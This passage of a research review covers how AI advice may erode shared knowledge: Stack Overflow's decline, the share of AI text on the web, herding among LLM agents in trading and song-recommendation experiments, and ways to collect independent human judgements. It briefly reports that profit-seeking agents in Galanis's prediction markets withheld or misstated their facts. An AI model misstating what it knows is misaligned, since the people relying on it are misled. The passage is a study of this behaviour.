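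Another extension lets contributions to general knowledge fall more slowly than effort does. If halving effort divides the contribution by only √2, the trap requires an elasticity above 8 instead of 4. A hospital might achieve something like this by automatically sending test results to a shared register, so that even a brief examination adds to the pool.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times and tracking what they contribute to shared knowledge. They recommend counting people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less. People might still share the same findings somewhere the researchers can't see, which also makes the decline of public question-and-answer sites hard to interpret. The short-run response may also differ greatly from what happens once habits and professional rules have adjusted.

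A low elasticity wouldn't make the problem disappear. In the first table, the elasticity is only 1, and welfare still falls from 0.91 to 0.52 as the advice improves. Measuring the elasticity would mainly help predict whether to expect an abrupt collapse or a gradual decline.

### Does general knowledge come only from people?

In the basic model, AI never adds to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model with "synthetic data", a fixed amount of new general knowledge that AI systems add each period. General knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, because some arrives even if people make no effort. More accurate advice about individual cases still reduces both effort and general knowledge.

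Even a small contribution of this kind can change the outcome. In the first table's example, if AI systems add 1 unit of precision each period, about 5% of what people add without AI, welfare peaks at about 0.93 and never falls below 0.90 after that, even if the advice is so accurate that people stop making any effort. Without the contribution, welfare would eventually fall to zero. The same contribution also prevents the collapse in the example with an elasticity of 5, where welfare rises towards 0.90 as the advice improves. These figures depend on how fast the facts change. If D were ten times as large, the same contribution would support a long-run welfare of only about 0.57.

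In the equations, the contribution could also come from people. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out people whose main work is producing and maintaining general knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in evolutionary anthropology, who no longer bear children but use decades of experience to help younger relatives. Senior practitioners who train others and correct professional standards don't work for the reward that AI advice reduces. Adding even a few of them to the model removes the endpoint where general knowledge falls to zero. In medicine, researchers and drug-safety staff have a similar role, but they rely partly on ordinary doctors to look for the reactions that go into a register.

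AI may also help people contribute. Kallel and El Louadi note that time saved on routine cases could go into harder problems, and that an assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report. People might then add as much to general knowledge as before with less effort.

How much AI can contribute on its own depends on what it takes to check a result. AI systems now prove new theorems, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof without new observations. A computer can also test each candidate in games and in searches for faster algorithms. In these fields, the assumption that only people produce general knowledge is false, and it is too strong in parts of science. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now a resource for all biologists, although it learned from structures that laboratories had already measured.

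The assumption is closer to the truth when a result depends on new observations that people must choose to make. An AI system might infer from a drug's chemistry that it could injure the liver, but someone has to test patients who take it to find out how often it does. The hospital can schedule a blood test for every patient three weeks after the first tablet and send the results to a register, so that collecting the evidence doesn't depend on each doctor's curiosity or on what the doctor or the assistant believes.

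But if doctors order the test only when they suspect a problem, a reassuring answer from the assistant can lead them to skip the test that would have proved it wrong. The assistant can't make up for the missing result by reasoning more. A developer could design the assistant to recommend the test whenever the published evidence is thin, so that asking for advice leads to new evidence.

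## What people publish now that they can ask an AI

The models of costly learning predict that people will gather less evidence once they can ask an AI. If they do, less evidence should reach the public record. Researchers can't easily count the tests that people never ran, but they can measure how much people publish, how varied it is and how much of it an AI wrote.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

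On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions. The answers stay public, and developers have used them to train language models. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, activity on the site fell relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. The 2024 version in *PNAS Nexus* put the relative fall at 25% within six months. Some people on the comparison sites presumably used ChatGPT too, so the true effect may have been larger.

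The number of questions has since fallen by about 99%. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 969 new questions in the site's public database for September 2026, compared with 109,120 for November 2022. The real decline is probably a little steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones.

AI didn't cause all of the decline. Monthly questions had already fallen by almost half between their peak in March 2014 and the release of ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. The decline may also reinforce itself, because people have less reason to ask once the people who used to answer have left. A small change in the reward for posting could then cause a very large fall in posts. We therefore can't use the counts to estimate the elasticity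 of effort that knowledge collapse depends on in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model.

*Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues in which ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. Many programmers now ask an assistant instead, and what they learn usually stays in a private conversation. Public collections of chats such as WildChat capture only a small part of these conversations.

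### Did only the easy questions disappear?

The pool loses little if people stop posting questions that an assistant can already answer. Stack Overflow made a similar point in its reply to reports of its decline, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and the company says developers also report asking more advanced ones.

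Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to classify the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, 30 for each day from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%. The team checked the model's labels against the 124 questions, out of an initial 324, on which four human annotators all agreed, so the check covered the clearer cases. The complexity of the code in people's questions also rose, to about 5% above its earlier trend across 13 languages.

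The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where models had the most training text. Questions on rare topics gained share. For example, the share of questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. Programming languages with more questions before ChatGPT also tended to lose more of them afterwards. This suggests that people first stopped posting questions the assistants could already answer.

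Easy questions went first, but most of the advanced ones have gone too. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, which would offset a drop of up to 72% in the total. But Han and colleagues estimate that question volume across 30 languages ended up about 80% below its earlier trend, and the site's raw monthly count fell by about 96% between November 2022 and December 2025. If 15% of all questions in November 2022 were advanced, there were about 16,400 of them that month. In September 2026, the site received only 969 questions of any kind.

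Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, come closer to measuring whether questions are new rather than just hard. They sorted users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release and followed them for the year after. Regular users who had mainly answered questions kept asking roughly as many as before, and more of their questions were about new and fast-growing topics. This is the best evidence that people still brought new problems to the site after they could ask an AI. However, the data end in November 2023, and the number of questions has fallen much further since then.

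The same people posted fewer answers, which is where programmers usually share what they have found out. Users who had mainly asked questions began to answer more, but their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Some of these users were probably posting an assistant's answers under their own names. A reader would count such an answer as another programmer's experience, although it may not contain any.

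It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine. Han and colleagues point out that software engineering lacks the institutional protections of licensed professions, so doctors may keep reporting cases for longer than programmers kept posting. But lost case reports would be harder to replace than lost programming posts, because an AI system can test code by itself but not the effects of a drug.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

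The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that don't. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles received fewer views than the others. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, especially the newer ones, but this result was inconclusive.

Later figures mostly concern readers. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in views of some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, but could not determine whether language models caused it. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while automated crawlers pushed total visits up. Fewer readers may eventually mean fewer editors, since people have to visit an article to notice a mistake in it.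 But *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models make it easier for newcomers to start editing, though they also raise the standard for contributions.

Even a clear fall in Wikipedia editing would be weak evidence that people are sharing fewer first-hand observations, because Wikipedia forbids original research and asks editors to rely on published sources. A doctor who noticed an odd blood test result couldn't report it there. If editors left, readers would lose a good summary of what others had found, but the findings would still exist.

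### More alike, but in what way?

AI help can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which people who got AI help wrote more creative stories, but their stories were more alike. The paper also describes later work in which people who brainstormed with a language model produced a narrower range of ideas than people without one.

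The average effect seems to be small. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 results from 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The increase was larger when the task limited which ideas would fit than when people could let their minds wander.

Web pages show a similar pattern. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They measured how similar pairs of pages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pages that a detector identified as AI-written or AI-assisted averaged 0.070, compared with 0.053 for the rest. That is a third higher but still close to zero, so two randomly chosen AI pages have little in common. Pages were also more similar overall in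 months with more AI text. But the share of AI text rose through most of the period, so another change over those years, such as a growing number of commercial pages, could explain the correlation. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniform writing style.

None of this measures whether evidence is being lost. A story writer has no private evidence about a fact that others are trying to establish. How similar the wording is also doesn't show whether texts contain the same evidence. If two doctors ask the same assistant to draft their notes, the notes may be worded almost identically yet report blood tests from different patients, and fifty notes in different styles may all repeat one answer. A direct test would give each participant a different piece of evidence and count how many pieces appeared in the finished texts.

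### The range of topics in science

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) summarises a study by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists who use AI publish and are cited three to five times as much, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Scientists' work is to publish first-hand evidence, so this narrowing might leave some questions without any new evidence. Much of the AI in the study is machine learning that scientists used to analyse data, often years before chatbots existed. The study therefore shows what may happen when researchers move towards problems that suit a tool, but it is weaker evidence about people who defer to an assistant's answers. Scientists who take up AI may also have been more productive to begin with.

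*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for the effect of language models in particular by measuring how much pairs of papers differed in topic each year from 2015 to 2025. Science remained about as varied, except in computer science, where papers grew steadily more alike. That trend began well before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on subjects such as deep learning, and it has slowed slightly since 2021.

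The two results are compatible, because an average over random pairs of papers isn't a sensitive test. Two randomly chosen papers hardly overlap in any year, so if a topic that accounted for one paper in a thousand disappeared and its researchers moved to several larger fields, the average would barely change, even though nobody would be gathering evidence on that topic any more. Conversely, a hundred teams that all study one drug reduce the variety of topics, but they add a great deal of independent evidence if each examines its own patients.

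### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of AI writing across the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use to train AI models, and ran them through two programs that detect AI writing. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

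This isn't simply the share of pages that the detectors flagged, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human ones and flags 20% of all pages. The true share is then

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 23%.

Visokay and colleagues made a more elaborate correction of this kind. They estimated how often human text is wrongly flagged as AI text partly from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. They estimated how often AI text is missed from test sets of known origin. They let both error rates vary with features such as the text's language and length.

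*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. It found signs of AI in 10% of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages entirely in English. Pew didn't correct for AI pages that the detector missed. This would explain the whole gap only if the detector caught about 30% of AI pages, so differences in how the teams selected pages and set the detector's threshold probably matter too. Both teams found a steep rise, but the current level is uncertain.

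Both figures include pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The share among newer pages is higher, as the table shows. The last row comes from the marketing agency Graphite's study *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averaged the results of three detectors.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
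| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50%, mainly AI-written |

A reasonable estimate for new English text is therefore between a third and a half. The studies disagree on whether the share is still rising. Graphite's figure has hardly moved since early 2025, but it covers only articles and lists. The Pew Research Center's figure for newer pages is based on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, and Pew notes that these are not a random sample.

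Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. On US government and university sites, the share was about 6%. A developer who gives more weight to well-connected or official sources will therefore train on less AI text than the overall share of pages suggests.

A detector also can't show where the evidence in a text came from. If a doctor examines a patient, dictates the findings and has an assistant write the report, the detector may flag the report even though it contains a new private signal. It may also miss a note that a doctor wrote in their own words but that only repeats an assistant's opinion.

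## AI agents that decide in people's place

People can also hand the decision itself to an AI agent, a system that acts on their behalf. In May 2026, the trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts and let them trade (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). A hospital could have an agent read each patient's record and decide whether to continue the drug. Colleagues could still learn from these decisions if each one reflected the patient's blood test, but not if the agents copied one another.

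### How a moving price changes the reasons to herd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, eight traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal about which, which is right 70% of the time. Each trader also sees the earlier trades and the current price.

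The doctors in the cascade model stop using their own tests after two matching decisions because they compare their belief with a fixed cutoff of 50%. Traders instead compare their estimate with a price that moves. After two purchases, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is 84.5%, so a market maker who updates by Bayes' rule sets the price at 84.5. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and should sell. Because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, traders can profit only from their own signal. When they trade on it, their trades move the price to reflect that signal too.

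This protection disappears if the price moves too slowly. In a second version of the experiment, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that something has changed the asset's value, so it treats most trades as noise. Traders with a signal know that something has changed, so after two purchases they should buy even if their own signal is bad. In a third version the price never moves, which puts traders in the same position as the doctors.

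| How the price responds to trades | Price after two purchases | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Best choice for that trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 84.5 | 70 | Sell |
| Slowly | 58 | 69 | Buy |
| Not at all | 50 | 70 | Buy |

### What the trading agents did

Hansen and Lee used the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Before each trade, every agent stated what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers could see when the signal would not change its decision.

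When the price responded fully, the agents planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The agents planned the same trade whatever the signal (a cascade trade) in 9% of decisions, and the professionals in 19%. When the price responded slowly, cascade trades fell to zero for the agents and to 12% for the professionals. All the agents' cascade trades went against the crowd, so none was herding.

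The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored what other traders' actions revealed. In about 63% of their explanations, they valued the asset using only their own signal, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. An agent that values the asset this way will sell at any price above 70, even with a good signal. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although the asset was worth only about 7 if the price correctly reflected the earlier trades. In the versions with a slow or fixed price, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the agents never herded.

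This habit costs the agents money, but it lets others see their evidence, as people's reluctance to join a cascade does. A hospital with such agents could learn a lot about the drug from their decisions, but individual patients would get worse decisions than the combined evidence allowed.

The agents behaved almost the same when Hansen and Lee described them as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, or raised the reward to a million pounds per unit of experimental currency. Llama 3 sometimes herded when the researchers used red for good signals and green for bad ones, but direct advice had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the agents, at the relevant turns, that following the herd was the best choice, the agents herded in nearly half of all decisions in the slow-price and fixed-price versions. With the slow price, this raised their average expected payoff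 from 3.8 to 15 units. A firm that tuned its agents for profit might therefore make them herd, although in this experiment the researchers told the agents when to do so.

### Agents that choose by popularity

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much more herding in 13 experiments, each with a different model. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing what others had recommended, while agents in 16 separate groups of 720 saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

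The researchers compared the results with Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. They measured how far seeing the counts shifted the distribution of choices. When the titles were in random order, the average shift across models was about nine times as large as the shift among people. When the titles were ranked, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, when the titles were ranked, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who saw no counts.

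The human groups also corrected themselves more reliably than the AI groups. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. The AI groups showed no consistent improvement.

Models designed to reason before answering herded less than other models. The other models' average shift was 2.4 times as large when titles were in random order and 3.2 times as large when they were ranked. GPT-5 came close to the human result when titles were ranked, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, shifted more than eight times as much as people did. However, models that herded less didn't necessarily correct themselves.

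The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to recordings and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human experiment is needed. The agents also had no private signals, no factual question to answer and no reward for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether they would ignore private evidence if they had it.

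The experiment does show how popularity can affect which evidence agents gather. An agent choosing from 48 titles has little besides the popularity counts to guide it, and a song that no agent picks can't receive a recommendation, however good its lyrics are. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, their choices shifted less, but they still herded.

### When agents must work out what others know

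Galanis gave three agents separate facts and had them trade in a prediction market, which gave them a reason to use what they knew. They traded on a yes-or-no question whose answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Together the agents always knew enough to answer it. The next table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), comparing the four most capable teams from January 2026 with teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from April.

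| When the answer is yes | What each agent knows | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are true | One fact | 66% | 81% |
| All three are true (one is false) | One fact | 87% | 100% |
| All three are true (and they are) | One fact | 44% | 51% |
| Exactly two are true (all three are) | Two facts | 22% | 17% |

The last task is the hardest, although each agent knows more. The three facts, A, B and C, are all true. The first agent knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B, so no agent can tell whether the fact it's missing is true. The first agent should therefore set the price at 0.5, and the second should leave it there.

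The third agent can work out the answer from that unchanged price. If C were false, the second agent would have known that A was true and C was false. It could also have inferred that B was true, because the first agent would have set the price at 0 if both B and C had been false. The second agent would then have known that exactly two facts were true and raised the price to 1. The price didn't change, so C must be true and the answer is no.

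The newer models were no better at this, but they made fewer confident mistakes. In January, 30% of all teams' markets on this task ended with a price close to the wrong answer. In April, 10% did, and 66% ended near 0.5, which gives no indication of the answer. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

Any two agents could have solved the hardest task by sharing their facts, but letting them post public comments didn't detectably improve accuracy. The agents were competing for profit, so they had a reason to keep quiet, and they withheld or misstated their facts more often in the harder tasks. In theory, the market should still have pooled the information. Agents also had nothing to lose on their last turn by revealing what they knew, but the first two traders were hardly more open then.

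Agents can fail to share information even when they have no reason to hide it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested teams of agents on 65 decisions in which the facts known to every agent favored the wrong option. In one, a team must choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Each fact alone is easy to dismiss, but together they rule out the bridge.

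Across 15 models, teams of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what they all already knew without asking what others might know. Larger teams did worse, while simple discussion rules helped considerably.

People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on facts that only one member knew. In three of Li and colleagues' tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, while people who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%, so dividing the facts reduced accuracy more for the models than for people.

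### Whose answers models follow

The source of an answer also affects how closely models follow it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them that a group of friends, human experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. The researchers made these answers up, and half were wrong.

When nine experts had supposedly given a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when the answer supposedly came from nine other language models. The models got about 11% of these questions wrong without any advice, so wrong answers from other models had only a small effect. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

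When a human expert and a language model disagreed about a reading question, 91% of the changes in the models' answers were towards the expert's answer. So an agent that reads a doctor's note may give it an expert's weight even when the note only repeats another AI assistant's answer.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found no such preference. Nine models played a clinician, a lawyer or an investment analyst, and gave almost equal weight to human and AI advisers. The researchers had told the models each adviser's accuracy, which was the same for humans and AIs. Bajaj and Tiganj gave no accuracy figures, so their models may have relied on the word "expert" instead.

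The models weighed advice against their own signal differently from task to task. In the legal task, where each piece of evidence was right 55% of the time, they gave an adviser's decision nearly twice the weight of their own signal. In the investment task, where each piece was right 70% of the time, they gave their own signal slightly more weight. If agents deciding in sequence consistently applied the weights from the legal task, the second would copy the first, and everyone after it would follow a single signal that was right only 55% of the time. The tasks also differed in subject, so the accuracy of the evidence may not be the only reason the weights changed.

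### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave agents very different things to work with.

| Experiment | Evidence that others lacked | What agents saw of others | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A signal, right 70% of the time | Trades and a price | Profit |
| Galanis | One or two facts | Trades, a price and sometimes comments | Profit |
| Li and colleagues | Separate facts | Discussion | A correct group decision |
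| Hashemi and colleagues | None | Popularity counts | Recommending songs |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | None | Made-up answers | Answering the question |

Only the first three tested whether agents pool separate evidence. The pattern probably arises because models rely on explicit, easy-to-use information and are worse at inferring the reasons for someone else's actions. Hansen and Lee told agents how reliable their own signal was, but the agents had to work out what other people's trades meant. In the song experiments, agents saw explicit popularity counts and had no private signal to weigh against them.

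Small differences in what agents see can also change their decisions. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but shared it far more often when 20 of its 100 contacts had, although the proportion was the same.

The choice of model also explains part of the disagreement, since reasoning models herded less in the song experiments. But the trading agents ran on older models and still avoided herding, so newer models alone can't account for the difference. No experiment varied the task, the incentive and the visible information one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

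### Separate evidence, same model

A thousand copies of one model can still contribute a thousand separate pieces of evidence if each reads a different patient's blood tests. If they all read the same published trials, they have only the evidence in those trials, even if their instructions or personalities differ.

Copies can still misread separate evidence in the same way. Hansen and Lee found an extreme case when they used red for good signals and green for bad ones. Each copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its own signal, but they all reversed its meaning and traded the wrong way in every decision, whether the signal was good or bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

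Adding more copies of an AI agent doesn't correct a mistake they all share, just as adding more doctors doesn't correct a mistake that comes from their shared adviser. If something made every copy of a medical agent reverse its test results in the same 5% of cases, the majority vote would be wrong 5% of the time, even with a very large number of copies.

Using different models might reduce such shared mistakes, but there is little direct evidence of this in groups whose agents hold separate information. In Galanis's markets, teams whose members differed more in general ability had fewer extreme errors, but their typical result was no better. Only four of the twelve January teams mixed models, and models that differ in ability may still misread evidence in the same way.

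## Ways to collect judgements before the AI shapes them

An AI of any kind needs people's own evidence to learn from, so using several different models, updating slowly or having separate systems for each topic can't recover a judgement that nobody recorded. A doctor's view of a patient is most independent before the doctor sees the assistant's answer, so some designs try to record it then. Others give people a reason to gather or reveal evidence that would otherwise stay out of the pool.

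### Judging first and consulting second

In the news-story experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, people gave the AI more weight if they saw its answer before forming their own impression. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure that avoids this. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI in which the second person votes only when needed.

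If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The next table applies this to doctors who are each right 70% of the time. Three such doctors voting without AI would be right 78.4% of the time. If the third voted only to break ties, each case would need an average of 2.42 doctors.

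| AI alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Doctors needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

The tree overrules the AI only when both doctors disagree with it. Two independent doctors who agree are right 84.5% of the time, so overruling helps if the AI is less accurate than that and does harm if it is more accurate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a hospital would do better to overrule it only after three doctors in a row disagreed, which would make the hospital right 91% of the time and require 1.47 doctors per case on average.

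Berger and colleagues tried the tree on existing human and AI judgements from six datasets, two about skin cancer, two about geopolitical forecasts, one about deepfake videos and one about whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. In five of them, people's judgements matched each other more closely than they matched the AI's, which makes the second person more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

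A hospital that cared only about accuracy in cases like these would therefore use the AI alone. Berger and colleagues recommend the tree where law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision. The tree also records what the first doctor thought before seeing any advice, a benefit they don't measure. Later readers and the developers of the next model can treat that record as separate evidence. This benefit is limited because, to save labour, nobody asks the second doctor when the first agrees with the AI.

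The hospital can also choose which mistakes to risk. If it sets the AI to flag possible harm in every case, one doctor's suspicion is enough to raise an alarm. That suits a search for rare side effects but produces more false alarms.

Since the judgements came from earlier studies, the results don't show how people would behave in such a system. Doctors who know that an AI will check their answer may put less thought into it, for example.

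### Reserving some people to decide alone

*Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) considers a more forceful way to prevent cascades by making some people decide before they can copy anyone. Suppose 21 doctors with q = 0.7 decide alone, and everyone else then sees their decisions. The majority of the 21 is right 97.4% of the time, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary cascade.

The 21 doctors and their patients are worse off, because the doctors make 6.3 mistakes between them on average, compared with about 3.8 if they had decided in the usual sequence. For every later doctor, the chance of error falls from 15.5% to 2.6% or less. After about 20 more doctors have decided, the group as a whole has made fewer mistakes than it would have in the usual sequence.

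A large profession needs few such people. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) notes that the best number of them grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. At q = 0.7, a profession ten times as large needs roughly 25 more of them.

However, if only a fixed group at the start decides alone, there is some chance that everyone after it is wrong forever. Peres and colleagues prove that this chance disappears if independent deciders keep appearing, but less and less often. Under their formula with q = 0.7, about the first 24 people decide alone, and each later person t does so with a probability of about 24/t, which is about 2.4% for the thousandth person. In the long run, the chance of error falls as about 7/t, even though nobody knows which earlier people decided alone.

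Another option is to ask everyone to lean somewhat against the favoured action. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation* finds that a planner who cared about later people would want individuals to do this, and to do it more strongly the likelier the action looks to be right. It also describes a system of payments that would make them willing to do so.

In these models, people can reveal what they know only by acting on it, so one patient may get worse treatment for the sake of later patients. A hospital can avoid this if doctors take a few minutes to record their own judgement and still treat the patient on all the evidence.

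Software agents can publish their observations too. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms*, model agents that use a language model to read a person's comments, see what earlier agents decided, and then decide whether to flag the person for hate speech. They prove that such agents always end up in a cascade. They propose that agents publish what they observed until the shared belief passes a threshold, and then herd, which postpones the cascade but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with invented users, revealing more observations delayed the herding but exposed more private information, because the observations come from people's text.

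### Recommendations that make people explore

Recording judgements doesn't help if nobody has tried the option being judged. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) ask how an adviser who sees every result could get people to try an option that looks worse. The people in their model have no private signals, so it addresses evidence that nobody has gathered, not evidence that people have but ignore.

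In a medical version of one of their examples, the benefit of treatment A is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and that of treatment B anything from −5 to 5. Each treatment works equally well for everyone, so one patient's result shows its exact benefit. The first patient takes A because its average benefit is higher (2 against 0). If the adviser publishes the result, the second patient tries B only when A's benefit is below 0, which has a one-in-six chance. If A's benefit is 0 or more, nobody ever tries B.

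Now suppose the adviser keeps the result private and recommends B whenever A's benefit was 1 or less. A second patient who gets this recommendation knows only that A's benefit lies between −1 and 1. The average of that range is 0, so B looks just as good, and the chance that the second patient tries it doubles to one in three. Later patients will accept B even after better results for A, because the recommendation might mean that someone has already tried B and done well. Only a limited number of patients have to explore, however many arrive.

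Kremer and colleagues report that the navigation company Waze did something similar. Its president said it sometimes sent drivers down a road because it had no information about that road.

An adviser can recommend untested options only as long as people believe its recommendations. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, calculate the limit. Suppose a new film has a 40% chance of being good, and people will watch it only if they think the chance is at least 50%. The platform's research recognises a good film 20% of the time and never mistakes a bad film for a good one. When the research finds nothing, the platform can still recommend the film to up to 29% of users. At that limit, a user who gets a recommendation, without knowing what the research found, has an even chance of seeing a good film. If the research recognised only 10% of good films,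 the limit would be 17%, and with no research it would be zero. Under the best policy, the platform recommends a new product to very few people at first, gradually increases the number, and stops if good news never comes.

These methods prevent the adviser from being fully candid. People may know the policy, and following it is worthwhile given what they know, but they mustn't know whether a particular recommendation is a test. If A's benefit was 0.5, the adviser sends a patient to B while knowing that A is the better bet. A doctor could hardly reconcile that with informed consent. In *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, Hörner argues that firms should subsidise people who get such advice, and warns that users who realise they are test subjects will trust the service less.

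A medical assistant has more honest options. It can say that the evidence is thin and recommend a blood test, or tell the patient about a clinical trial. It can also wait to answer until the doctor has entered a finding, which hides nothing if the doctor knows the rule. Fewer people may agree to explore when asked openly, so learning may be slower.

The method can be unsafe even when it is fully open. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who can't lie and can only change how accurate each person's private signal is, while everyone knows the accuracy. After two matching decisions, when the public belief is 84.5%, a well-meaning planner could end the cascade by giving the next doctor a test that is right more than 84.5% of the time, because the doctor would then use it. But a planner who wanted to sell the drug would sometimes do best to make signals less accurate,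 so that people had less reason to go against a favourable crowd.

### Showing where a verdict came from

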